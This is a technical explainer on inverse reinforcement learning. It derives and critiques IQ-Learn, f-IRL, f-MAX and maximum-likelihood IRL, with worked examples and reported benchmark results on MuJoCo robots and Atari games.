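max over Q:  J*(Q) = E_ρE[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

The first term increases the implied reward of the expert's actions. The second holds down the value of the starting states, so Q can't assign a high reward to everything.

### When the objective is concave

Suppose Q is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. V(s), the log of a sum of exponentials, is a convex function of these entries. The implied reward, Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], subtracts V, so it is concave. Applying a concave, non-decreasing φ keeps it concave, and −(1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] is concave too. J* is therefore concave, so every local maximum is global. Garg and colleagues show that with a strongly convex penalty, the maximum of J* is the only solution of the original IRL problem.

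The squared penalty doesn't meet the condition on φ, since x − x²/4 rises only until x = 2 and then falls. Garg and colleagues extend the proof to this case. For any fixed policy, the best reward satisfies φ'(r) = ρ_π/ρ_E. This ratio can't be negative, so the best reward is at most 2. The solution is still unique, but J* need not be concave at Q-functions that imply rewards above 2, and training can pass through such Q-functions before it reaches the solution.

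An objective that is concave in Q also need not be concave in the weights of a neural network. For example, if a network computes Q as the product of two weights, w₁w₂, the objective −(Q − 1)² is concave in Q but not in the weights. It reaches its maximum of 0 at the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but it is −1 halfway between them, at (0, 0), which is impossible for a concave function. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so training that starts there stays there. IQ-Learn's guarantee of a single solution therefore applies to tabular Q-functions, but all the larger experiments use networks.

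Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, obtain guarantees for a wider class of Q-functions by not eliminating the policy. Without the entropy term and the penalty, IQ-Learn's J(π,Q) is identical to their objective:

E_ρE[Q(s,a) − E_{a'∼π}Q(s,a')]

The SPOIL algorithm alternates between choosing the Q-function that maximises this gap and gradually shifting the policy towards actions with high Q-values. If every policy's Q-function is a weighted sum of known features, SPOIL comes within ε of the expert's performance with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². For general function classes, the number grows as 1/ε⁴. These results don't require the expert's policy to belong to a known class, but they assume that SPOIL finds the best Q-function in its class at each step, which gradient descent on a neural network may fail to do.

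### What the reward penalties do

For a given φ, the learner minimises the following difference between its own occupancy measure and the expert's, minus its entropy:

d(ρ_π, ρ_E) = max over r:  E_ρE[φ(r)] − E_ρπ[r]

Restricting or penalising the reward in different ways produces different distances.

| Restriction or penalty on the reward | Distance the learner minimises |
|---|---|
| r stays between −R and R | 2R × total variation distance |
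| r changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs | K × Wasserstein-1 distance |
| Penalty of c·r², averaged over the expert's data | χ² divergence / (4c) |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it depends on how far apart the states are. The χ² divergence here is the sum of (ρ_π − ρ_E)²/ρ_E, where ρ_E is the expert's frequency.

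The χ² case is easy to derive. Each state-action pair contributes ρ_E(r − c·r²) − ρ_π·r to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E) / (2c)

With c = 1/4, the reward is 2(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E). It is zero where the learner and expert go equally often, approaches 2 where only the expert goes, and is −4 where the learner goes three times as often as the expert. It has no lower limit, which can make training unstable.

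To use total variation, Garg and colleagues bound the Q-values. If the reward lies between −R and R, no Q-value can exceed (R + log|A|)/(1 − γ) in absolute value, where |A| is the number of actions. With R = 0.5, two actions and γ = 0.99, that limit is about 119. Keeping Q within the limit doesn't guarantee that the reward stays between −R and R, because two large Q-values can still differ by a lot. For the Wasserstein distance, they penalise steep gradients. They found total variation less effective than the other two and the Wasserstein version harder to stabilise in complex environments, so their main results with access to an environment use χ².

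The IQ-Learn paper also tests other f-divergences on Lunar Lander, with one recorded trajectory and no access to the environment. Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and χ² performed about equally well, and KL did worse. Rewriting the formula for the reverse KL improved its performance noticeably, which may be because the original formula gives every state-action pair a reward of −1 when learner and expert match, while the rewritten one gives 0.

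According to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, a quadratic penalty limits the size of the reward and adds curvature to the objective, but it need not make the reward smooth, so two similar states can still have very different rewards. Zhou and colleagues quantify the benefit of this curvature in a related adversarial algorithm, which penalises both the reward and the policy's departure from a reference policy. With N demonstrations and K episodes of the learner's own experience, the error shrinks roughly as 1/N + 1/K. In many earlier guarantees it shrinks with the square root of the data, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice. However, the error here is measured against the best solution of the penalised problem, which is not exactly the expert's policy.

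### A worked example with one state

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in an environment with one state and two actions, a and b, both of which lead back to that state. The expert chooses a 90% of the time.

Without a penalty, φ(x) = x and the objective simplifies to

J*(Q) = 0.9 Q(a) + 0.1 Q(b) − V

This is the average log-probability of the expert's actions, the quantity that behavioural cloning maximises. The best policy therefore matches the expert exactly, which requires Q(a) − Q(b) = log(0.9/0.1) = log 9 ≈ 2.20. Adding the same constant to both Q-values leaves J* unchanged, so the level of Q is undetermined. The ambiguity is greater in larger environments because, as Kang shows, one can add a different constant in every state.

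Now take φ(x) = x − x²/4. Two conditions determine the solution. The best reward satisfies φ'(r) = ρ_π/ρ_E, which gives

r(a) = 2(1 − π(a)/0.9)  and  r(b) = 2(1 − π(b)/0.1)

The policy must also be proportional to exp(Q). Both actions lead to the same next state, so their rewards differ by the same amount as their Q-values:

log(π(a)/π(b)) = Q(a) − Q(b) = r(a) − r(b)

Solving these together gives π(a) ≈ 0.829, r(a) ≈ 0.16 and r(b) ≈ −1.42. The learner chooses a less often than the expert does.

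The penalty also fixes the level of Q. At γ = 0.99, Q(a) is about 34.4 and Q(b) about 32.8. These values are large and positive, even though the learner's average reward is about −0.11 per step, because the entropy bonus adds about 0.46 per step. The total of about 0.35 per step, divided by 1 − γ, gives a state value of about 34.5.

The learned policy doesn't match the expert exactly because the learner minimises the χ² divergence minus the policy's entropy. Lowering π(a) from the expert's 0.9 to 0.829 raises the divergence from 0 to 0.056 but raises the entropy by 0.13, so the objective improves. If the penalty on the reward is ten times weaker, the divergence counts ten times as much, and π(a) rises to about 0.891. The match becomes exact only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero, and then the level of Q is undetermined again.

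If r is instead bounded between −0.5 and 0.5, the two rewards can differ by at most 1, so π(a) can't exceed e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731. A bound of at least (log 9)/2 ≈ 1.10 lets the rewards differ by enough to reproduce the expert exactly.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the penalised policy stays close to the expert's but may not equal it. The gap is probably small in their experiments, because they gave entropy a weight between 0.0001 and 0.01. With a weight of 0.01 and the original penalty, π(a) in the example is about 0.899.

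### The algorithm for discrete actions

When there are few enough actions to sum over, V(s) is available exactly and IQ-Learn trains only a Q-network. Garg and colleagues say that this takes about 15 lines on top of standard soft Q-learning code:

1. Let the agent act with probabilities proportional to exp Q(s,a), and store its transitions.
2. Draw a batch that is half demonstrations and half stored transitions.
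3. Average φ(Q(s,a) − γV(s')) over the demonstrated transitions.
4. Average V(s) − γV(s') over the whole batch, and subtract it from the result of step 3.
5. Take a gradient step on Q that increases this difference, then go back to step 1.

Step 4 estimates (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]. The telescoping argument works for the occupancy measure of any policy, because each step's next state is the following step's current state whichever policy chose the actions. The stored transitions can therefore come from old versions of the policy. Averaging V(s₀) directly over the starting states is also possible, but Garg and colleagues found that the network then overfitted the values of those few states. The terms cancel exactly only when step t has weight γ^t, so the estimate is approximate if the buffer weights all steps equally.

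Step 3 uses one sampled next state instead of an average over all possible ones. In random environments, this biases a squared penalty, because squaring a noisy estimate adds the variance of the noise on average. Kang shows that for squared Bellman errors in general, the bias is γ² times the variance of V(s'), which is zero in a deterministic environment.

Like SQIL, IQ-Learn can teach an agent what to do in states that the expert never visited. Garg and colleagues tested this in a small environment where one action leads randomly to one of two states. The single demonstration passed through only one of them, so the agent had to discover which action leads back from the other. IQ-Learn and SQIL both scored the maximum of 100, while behavioural cloning scored 54 because it often chose the wrong action in the state the demonstration missed.

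### Continuous actions and purely recorded data

With continuous actions, IQ-Learn becomes an actor-critic method, as SQIL does. A policy network approximates exp(Q)/Z, and the algorithm alternates two updates:

1. With the policy fixed, adjust Q to increase J(π,Q), using V^π in place of V.
2. With Q fixed, adjust the policy to increase E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], which brings it closer to exp(Q)/Z.

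Training therefore involves two networks again, though the policy has a definite target at every step.

The continuous version also departs from the derivation by applying the squared penalty to the learner's transitions as well as the expert's. Garg and colleagues did this because it made the Q-values more stable. Al-Hafez and colleagues point out that the penalty then depends on the policy, so exp(Q)/Z no longer exactly solves the inner minimisation.

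In the offline version, the learner has only recorded demonstrations and no access to the environment. Both averages then use expert transitions. With the penalty c·r², the terms in γV(s') cancel, and the loss for a transition is

V(s) − Q(s,a) + c(Q(s,a) − γV(s'))²

This is the regularised cloning loss from which Reddy, Dragan and Levine derived SQIL, but without their penalty on the agent's own transitions. Its only information about the environment comes from the recorded next states. When Garg and colleagues removed that information by setting γ to 0, training on the pole-balancing task CartPole became unstable and the agent's returns fell sharply. With γ = 0.99, training converged.

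### Learning a reward that depends only on the state

AIRL's separable reward depends on the state alone, in the hope that it will still work if the environment changes. Garg and colleagues propose a variant of IQ-Learn with a similar aim. It takes the states in the first term of the objective from the expert, as before, but the actions from the learner:

max over Q:  E_{s∼ρE} E_{a∼π}[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

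Here π is a copy of exp(Q)/Z that the gradient step treats as fixed. In the original objective, the best reward for a state-action pair depends on ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a), which includes how often the learner and the expert each choose that action. When the numerator and denominator both use the learner's action probabilities, these cancel and leave only the ratio of the state marginals, ρ_π(s)/ρ_E(s). The best reward is then the same for every action in a state.

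The variant doesn't use the expert's actions, so it can learn from recordings that contain only states. However, it requires the next state that the learner's own action would lead to from an expert state, and the recordings don't show this unless the expert happened to choose the same action. A simulator or a learned model of the environment can provide that next state.

Garg and colleagues analyse an idealised version that solves the maximisation completely before each update to the fixed copy of the policy. They prove that the divergence between the learner's and expert's state marginals, minus the learner's entropy, never increases from one round to the next. They assume that φ is non-decreasing, and they don't prove that the process ends at the expert's state marginal. The practical algorithm instead updates the copy after every gradient step.

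In tests without expert actions, the variant needed more demonstrations than the standard version. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the standard version had matched the expert with one demonstration. The variant scored 2,507 with one and 3,465 with ten, against 3,533 for the expert. On Lunar Lander, the variant's score rose from 20 with one demonstration to 220 with ten.

### The original results

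Much of the interest in IQ-Learn comes from the returns that Garg and colleagues reported in 2021. Their main test used robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and a single demonstration from a trained program. They compared IQ-Learn with GAIL and two later methods: DAC, a version of GAIL that can learn from old experience, and ValueDICE, which learns a Q-function but trains it adversarially against the policy.

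| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn reached more than 92% of the expert's return on every task. Its lead over the other methods was largest on Humanoid, the most complex robot. Even with ten demonstrations, behavioural cloning scored 2,057 there, ValueDICE 2,001 and GAIL 372, compared with 5,288 for IQ-Learn. Ho and Ermon had matched the expert on a simulated humanoid with GAIL in 2016, so the adversarial methods' low scores may partly reflect how much data and tuning they received. The comparison did not include AIRL.

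The other large test used Atari video games, where the input is an image and the experts were again trained programs. With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn's average scores were:

| Game | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 21 |
| Breakout | 320 | 376 |
| Space Invaders | 807 | 823 |
| BeamRider | 3,025 | 4,295 |
| Seaquest | 2,349 | 2,393 |
| Qbert | 12,940 | 11,496 |

On the three games in the main comparison (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders), IQ-Learn converged after about 300,000 steps, while GAIL and ValueDICE stayed close to random play even after a million. Its scores, rescaled so that random play is 0 and the expert is 1, were three to seven times those of earlier methods such as SQIL. The published scores compare IQ-Learn with programs rather than human players, and on BeamRider it reached only about 70% of the program's score. *Learning to Imitate*, a Stanford AI Lab blog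 post about the method, nevertheless states that the agent reached human performance in all the Atari games.

The blog post also reports that IQ-Learn won a 2021 competition to imitate human players of Minecraft, using 20 to 40 demonstrations totaling under five hours. The agent was good at finding caves and making waterfalls, but it often abandoned a half-built house to start another. OpenAI's VPT, trained on 70,000 hours of data, later overtook it.

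## How does f-IRL learn a reward by matching the states an expert visits?

IQ-Learn's reward is implicit and has to be computed from the Q-function. f-IRL, which Ni and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead trains an explicit reward, a neural network r_θ(s) with weights θ that takes only the state as input. The aim is a reward whose maximum entropy policy visits each state as often as the expert does. Ni and colleagues derived a formula for how the mismatch between the policy's and the expert's state visits changes with θ, so f-IRL can improve the reward by gradient descent.

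f-IRL needs recordings of the expert's states but not their actions. A user can also skip the expert and specify the desired state frequencies directly, for example as a bell curve around a goal. AIRL needs a second network to absorb reward shaping, but f-IRL defines its reward as a function of the state alone, so one network is enough.

### How a change of reward changes the states visited

Suppose every episode lasts T steps after its starting state. Let η(s) be the number of times a trajectory visits state s. The state marginal is the average share of steps spent in s:

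ρ_θ(s) = E[η(s)] / T

Here ρ_θ(s) is the state marginal of the maximum entropy policy for the reward r_θ, and ρ_E(s) is the expert's state marginal. Neither uses discounting, and both exclude the starting state because no policy can influence it.

The derivation starts from the probability of a whole trajectory τ under the maximum entropy policy:

ρ_θ(τ) = p(τ) exp(Σ_t r_θ(s_t) / α) / Z

The factor p(τ) is the part of a trajectory's probability that comes from the environment's dynamics, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The temperature α is the weight on entropy. A lower temperature concentrates the policy on the trajectories with the highest reward.

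Now raise the reward of one state s* by a small amount δ. A trajectory that visits s* twice gains 2δ, and one that never visits it gains nothing. Because Z also grows, only the difference from the average matters. The probability of a trajectory changes by a fraction of about

δ (η(s*) − E[η(s*)]) / α

Trajectories with more visits to s* than average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

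Averaging over trajectories gives the effect on any state s:

dρ_θ(s) / dr(s*) = cov(η(s), η(s*)) / (αT)

The covariance is positive if trajectories that often visit s* also tend to visit s often. Raising the reward of a doorway therefore increases visits to the room behind it and reduces visits to rooms the agent could have entered instead.

The mismatch is an f-divergence between the two state marginals:

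D = Σ_s ρ_θ(s) f(u(s)),  where u(s) = ρ_E(s) / ρ_θ(s)

Changing ρ_θ(s) changes both the factor in front of f and the ratio inside it. The product rule gives the derivative of D with respect to ρ_θ(s):

h_f(u) = f(u) − u f'(u)

Chaining these steps together gives the gradient theorem of Ni and colleagues:

∇_θ D = (1/(αT)) cov( Σ_t h_f(u(s_t)), Σ_t ∇_θ r_θ(s_t) )

Each of the learner's trajectories gives two sums over its states, one of h_f and one of the reward gradient. The covariance measures how these sums vary together across trajectories. For the usual divergences, h_f decreases as u grows, so gradient descent raises the reward along trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the learner does.

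### An example with two states

In a single-step task, the agent goes to state x or state y. Both rewards start at zero, so the learner goes to each state half the time. The expert goes to x 80% of the time and to y 20% of the time. The temperature is 1. The density ratios are u(x) = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and u(y) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

If each state has its own adjustable reward, the gradient for r(x) simplifies to

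ρ_θ(x) ρ_θ(y) [h_f(u(x)) − h_f(u(y))]

With these frequencies, that is a quarter of the difference between the two values of h_f.

| Divergence | f(u) | h_f(u) | Gradient for r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | −u | −0.30 |
| Reverse KL | −log u | 1 − log u | −0.35 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2) | log 2 − log(1 + u) | −0.15 |

(This f gives twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which only rescales the gradient.)

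All three gradients are negative, so gradient descent raises r(x). The gradient for r(y) has the same size and the opposite sign. After one forward-KL step with a learning rate of 1, the rewards are 0.30 and −0.30, and the learner goes to x about 65% of the time. Training stops when r(x) − r(y) = log 4 ≈ 1.39, because the learner then goes to x four times as often as to y. At that point u is 1 in both states, h_f is the same for every trajectory, and the covariance is zero. As long as the reward can produce an exact match, the choice of divergence changes only the path to this solution.

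In this one-step task, the forward-KL gradient is the same as that of classical maximum entropy IRL except for its sign, because maximum entropy IRL maximises the likelihood of the expert's behaviour, while f-IRL minimises the divergence. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) derives the likelihood gradient as the expert's average reward gradient minus the learner's, which for r(x) is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

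In longer tasks, f-IRL and maximum likelihood differ. If the learner already visits a state as often as the expert does, the likelihood gradient for that state's reward is zero. f-IRL may still raise the reward if the state leads to others that the learner visits too rarely, because its covariance is between sums over whole trajectories.

### When the gradient is exact

The formula for trajectory probabilities doesn't hold in every environment. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives it for deterministic dynamics and a single starting state. Ni and colleagues use it without these restrictions.

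The formula can give the wrong probabilities when the dynamics are random. Suppose we change the example so that a fair coin, instead of the agent, decides between x and y. If r(x) − r(y) = log 4, the formula gives an 80% chance of reaching x, but the true chance is 50% whatever the reward. The formula is wrong because it treats the coin's result as the agent's choice. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, describes the standard fix, maximum causal entropy, under which an action can't depend on states that come after it. The soft Bellman equation already satisfies this condition, so a policy trained with it follows the causal model rather than the formula.

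f-IRL's gradient is therefore an approximation in random environments. This probably mattered little in the original experiments, because the simulated robots move deterministically and only their starting positions vary slightly at random.

### The algorithm

f-IRL repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward with maximum entropy reinforcement learning, and collect trajectories from it.
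2. Estimate the density ratio u(s) at the states in those trajectories.
3. Compute the covariance from the trajectories, and take a gradient step on the reward.

Step 2 depends on the form of the expert's data. If the user specifies ρ_E(s) as a formula, f-IRL fits a density model to the learner's states and divides one density by the other. If the data consists of recorded expert states, f-IRL uses a discriminator D(s) to compute the ratio as D/(1 − D). Because it still has a discriminator in this case, it is unclear whether f-IRL has removed the adversary.

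These steps bring back the nested loops of classical IRL, but Ni and colleagues shorten the inner one. Each round starts with the previous round's policy, Q-function and replay buffer, and trains for only ten more episodes before updating the reward with one or two gradient steps. This saves a lot of computation. However, the theorem, like the proof behind AIRL's discriminator step, assumes that the policy is optimal for the current reward, which ten episodes don't guarantee. f-IRL comes closer to meeting this assumption if the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to adapt in each round.

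### Adding expert trajectories to the gradient

f-IRL computes the covariance over the learner's own trajectories, which causes difficulty early in training. Suppose the learner in the two-state example goes to x only 1% of the time. The exact forward-KL gradient for r(x) is −0.79, which is large and has the correct sign. But f-IRL estimates the gradient from samples, and about 90% of batches of ten trajectories contain no visit to x. All ten trajectories are then identical, and the estimated gradient is zero. Under reverse KL, even the exact gradient is only −0.06.

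Ni and colleagues saw slow learning of this kind in environments with many state variables. When they had expert trajectories, they computed the covariance over an equal mixture of the learner's and the expert's trajectories. In the example, about 40% of the trajectories in the mixture go to x, so nearly every batch shows the difference between the two states.

The mixture biases the gradient. With the learner at 1%, the forward-KL gradient becomes about −19 instead of −0.79, and the reverse-KL gradient becomes −1.4 instead of −0.06. Both still have the right sign, and the error in their size matters less than it seems to because Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales each step by the typical size of recent gradients.

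According to Ni and colleagues, the bias disappears at convergence, when the learner's trajectories have the same distribution as the expert's. Matching the state marginals alone is enough to make the biased gradient zero, because the density ratio is then 1 in every state. If the learner can't match the expert exactly, though, following the biased gradient may lead to a different solution from the one that minimises the divergence.

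### Targets without an expert

A user can specify a state density to express preferences that are hard to demonstrate. Ni and colleagues suggest a low density for unsafe states, a uniform density for exploration, and a bell curve for reaching a goal.

Using the logarithm of the target density as the reward works in the two-state example, since log 0.8 − log 0.2 = log 4, but generally fails in longer tasks. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* that an agent that only maximises log density heads for the most likely state and stays there. The entropy bonus of a maximum entropy policy doesn't solve this, because it randomises actions without directly spreading out the states.

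The right reward also depends on how hard each state is to reach. Ni and colleagues started a moving point in the corner of a square room and set a uniform density over the room as the target. The log of the target density is the same everywhere, but the reward f-IRL learned rose with distance from the starting corner, which compensates for the difficulty of getting far away.

Users often know only relative preferences, such as 4 for x and 1 for y. To turn these into probabilities one divides by their total, which is 5 here but may be a difficult integral in a continuous space. Reverse KL makes this step unnecessary. Its h_f is

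1 − log ρ_E(s) + log ρ_θ(s)

If the specified density is too large by a factor of c, each step's term falls by log c and each trajectory's sum falls by T log c. This shift is the same for every trajectory, so it doesn't affect the covariance. In the example, the gradient for r(x) is −0.35 whether the densities are specified as 4 and 1 or as 0.8 and 0.2.

Forward KL nearly shares this property, which Ni and colleagues describe as special to reverse KL. For forward KL, h_f is −u, so the factor c multiplies the whole gradient. With 4 and 1, the gradient goes from −0.30 to −1.50, which amounts to a higher learning rate. Under Jensen-Shannon, the factor is inside log(1 + u) and changes the relative weight of different states, so in general no learning rate can correct for it.

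### What the state marginal leaves out

Two different policies can have the same state marginal. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an expert that moves clockwise around a circle and a learner that moves counterclockwise. Both visit every point equally often, so their state marginals match. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude from such cases that state marginal matching isn't strictly an imitation learning method. Matching occupancy measures over state-action pairs avoids this problem, because such a measure determines the policy.

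f-IRL can't fix this by finding a better reward. If the state is just a position on the circle, a full lap passes through the same states in either direction and earns the same total, so no reward on states can favour clockwise laps. If the state also includes velocity, clockwise and counterclockwise motion are different states, and their marginals no longer match. How much f-IRL loses therefore depends on what the state contains. The simulated robots' states include velocities, but a user who specifies a density over positions alone leaves the direction of movement open.

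Another way to capture direction is to match pairs of consecutive states, but the learner must then be able to make the same moves as the expert. Burnwal and colleagues note that this approach fails when the two have different dynamics, as when a slow robot imitates a fast one. The slow robot can't cover the same distance in one step, but it may still be able to spend its time in the same places, so matching state marginals is less restrictive here.

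### Matching distributions without keeping a reward

f-IRL wasn't the first method to match state marginals. In 2019, Ghasemipour and colleagues introduced f-MAX, which extends GAIL's adversarial training to most other f-divergences. f-MAX normally matches state-action pairs, but it matches state marginals if the discriminator sees only states.

With an optimal discriminator, f-MAX's reward for the policy is −h_f(u). This is log u − 1 for reverse KL and log(1 + u) − log 2 for Jensen-Shannon, which match the reward formulas of AIRL and GAIL, respectively, up to a constant. f-IRL instead uses h_f to update a separate reward.

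In the two-state example with reverse KL, f-MAX's rewards for x and y initially differ by log 1.6 − log 0.4 ≈ 1.39, and the difference shrinks to zero as the learner approaches the expert's frequencies. f-IRL's rewards start out equal and end up 1.39 apart. A new maximum entropy policy trained on f-MAX's final reward would go to each state half the time, whereas one trained on f-IRL's would go to x 80% of the time. Ni and colleagues call f-IRL's reward stationary because, in theory, a policy trained from scratch on the final reward will also match the expert's state frequencies.

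f-MAX doesn't need a reward to be useful. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a simulated arm to trace a wave on the surface of an imaginary cylinder, using a target distribution that they had written by hand. They also drew lines and points in space to guide the arm through a pushing task. The arm learned some of the behaviour, though it did far worse than ordinary reinforcement learning with the task's own reward.

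Lee and colleagues matched state marginals to train agents to explore. Their method gives the agent a pseudo-reward of log ρ*(s) − log ρ_π(s), where ρ* is the target state marginal and ρ_π is the agent's own. Because this reward changes whenever the policy does, simply alternating between updating the policy and the density model can lead to cycling, as AIRL's updates can. Lee and colleagues therefore use fictitious play, in which each responds to the average of the other's past versions. This produces a collection of past policies, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each episode. Together, these policies match the target marginal, but the pseudo-reward is then zero everywhere.

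Later work has also used h_f without a reward model. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé, 2026) trains a policy to adjust an image generator's settings while it turns noise into a picture. The "expert" is a set of real images with various amounts of noise added, so there are states to match but no actions to copy. The gradient changes each action's probability according to the sum of h_f over the states that follow, with a discriminator estimating the density ratio. On one image dataset, a single training run required up to 18 times less compute than an exhaustive search over settings. The reward isn't needed after training in this application, so the policy can be updated directly, which avoids f-IRL's nested loops.

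### The density-matching experiment

In 2020, Ni and colleagues tested whether f-IRL can match a specified density. They used Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that moves in a plane, and specified how often the arm's fingertip should be at each position. One target density was a bell curve, and the other was an equal mixture of two bell curves. They compared f-IRL with maximum entropy IRL and with adversarial methods, including the reverse-KL version of f-MAX.

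The other methods' state frequencies converged unstably. The forward-KL version of f-IRL ended with a lower forward KL than any of them, and the Jensen-Shannon version with a lower reverse KL. Ni and colleagues suggest that the other methods did worse because they minimise the divergence only approximately.

The set-up may also have favoured f-IRL, which can use a density directly. The other methods were designed for expert samples and had to use reweighted samples from the learner instead. The targets were also unusual, because each bell curve was centred at the limit of the arm's reach, so roughly half of it lay where the fingertip couldn't go. The scoring did, however, discard target samples outside the observation space. In a simpler test with a moving point and a bell curve in the middle of a square, all the methods brought both divergences close to zero.

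Estimating the learner's density took far more data than training its policy. In each of 800 rounds on Reacher, f-IRL trained the policy on ten episodes of 30 steps and then collected another 1,000 episodes to fit the density model. Over the whole run, the policy used 240,000 steps and the density model used 24 million. The fingertip's position has only two coordinates, and density models of this kind need much more data as the number of coordinates grows. For the walking robots, Ni and colleagues used expert trajectories and a discriminator instead.

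## Is the minimax game removed, or only solved in another way?

Maximum entropy IRL looks for a reward that maximises the gap between the expert's return and the learner's, and a policy that minimises it. Without the penalty ψ, this objective is also a log-likelihood, so solving the game is equivalent to finding the reward whose maximum entropy policy makes the expert's actions most probable. That is a maximisation with no opponent. Whether a method is adversarial therefore depends on how it solves the problem.

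### The likelihood identity

Let π_r be the maximum entropy policy for a reward r, with soft values Q and V. Taking the log of π_r = exp(Q − V) and substituting the soft Bellman equation gives

log π_r(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

Now add this up along an expert trajectory, with weight γ^t on step t. As in the derivation of IQ-Learn, the value terms cancel in pairs on average and leave only −V(s₀), even though V is the learner's soft value and the trajectory is the expert's. Averaging over the expert's trajectories and multiplying by 1 − γ gives

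E_ρE[log π_r(a|s)] = E_ρE[r(s,a)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

The log-likelihood of the expert's actions equals the expert's return minus the learner's soft value, V. In a one-step task (γ = 0) with rewards of 1 and 0, for example, V ≈ 1.31 and the learner chooses the two actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. If the expert chooses the first action 90% of the time, its return minus V is 0.9 − 1.31 = −0.41. The log-likelihood is 0.9 log 0.73 + 0.1 log 0.27, which is also −0.41.

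V(s₀), the log of a normalising sum, is the most reward plus entropy that any policy can collect from s₀. Subtracting it is therefore equivalent to minimising the IRL objective over policies, and the learner is needed only to compute it.

### When the two objectives differ

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that minimax IRL and maximum likelihood are equivalent with unlimited data. With a finite set of demonstrations, the proof requires deterministic dynamics. When transitions are random, the value of each observed next state differs from its expected value by V(s') − E[V(s')], and these differences may not cancel in a small sample.

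Suppose a fair coin sends the expert to x or y, and seven of ten demonstrations happen to reach x. No action influenced this, so the likelihood doesn't depend on r(x) − r(y). The minimax objective compares the recorded states with the learner's true average and contains

0.7r(x) + 0.3r(y) − 0.5r(x) − 0.5r(y) = 0.2[r(x) − r(y)]

It therefore favours a higher reward for x, as if the expert had chosen to go there. More demonstrations reduce this error, and a penalty or a bound on the reward limits its effect.

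The minimax form has an advantage in optimisation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it is a convex problem, while maximum-likelihood IRL is generally non-convex when the dynamics are random. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they also prove that the excess KL divergence between the expert's and learner's trajectories under minimax IRL shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank as 1/√n, so halving the excess now takes twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many. The new result holds even if no reward in the class reproduces the expert exactly, but it assumes that the learner finds the best reward. Since the minimax problem itself is convex, the difficulty with AIRL must then come from how it searches for a solution or from its neural networks.

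### ML-IRL: maximum likelihood in a single loop

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, turned the likelihood into an algorithm, ML-IRL, with an explicit reward network r_θ. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Make the new policy proportional to exp(Q).
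3. Sample one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted gradients of r_θ along each trajectory, and move θ in the direction of the expert's sum minus the learner's.

The exact likelihood gradient has the same form as step 4, but with trajectories from the optimal policy for the current reward. ML-IRL instead uses a policy that has taken only one improvement step since the last reward update. The convergence proof bounds the resulting error by showing that the policy tracks the optimal one as the reward changes. Each policy step shrinks the error in the Q-values by a factor of γ, and each reward update adds at most twice the largest change it can make to the Q-values. If a reward update changes them by at most 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the error settles at no more than 2 × 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.2. The reward must therefore change slowly compared with the policy.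 Zeng and colleagues call this a two-timescale method.

With suitable step sizes, the policy's error and the squared likelihood gradient, averaged over K rounds, both shrink as 1/√K. This guarantees an approximate stationary point, where the gradient is nearly zero. If the reward is linear in its weights, the expected likelihood is concave and a stationary point is a global maximum.

The proof has three demanding assumptions:

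- Under every policy, the state distribution must approach a long-run distribution at a geometric rate from any starting state, and every state must be reachable from every other. An absorbing state violates this.
- The reward's gradient must be bounded and must change smoothly with the weights. The experiments used ReLU networks, whose gradients jump when a unit switches on or off.
- Step 1 must give exact soft Q-values. In practice, Zeng and colleagues ran soft actor-critic for ten episodes and then took one reward step.

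Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, call the requirement for accurate soft Q-values intractable in practice. Their version takes a single soft Q-learning step per reward update and still converges, but the guaranteed rate falls to K^(−1/8), so halving the error bound takes 256 times as many rounds instead of four times as many. They also prove that the solution is globally optimal as the networks become infinitely wide, because the objective becomes nearly concave in the reward's weights. Their experiments used networks with two layers of 64 units, far from that limit.

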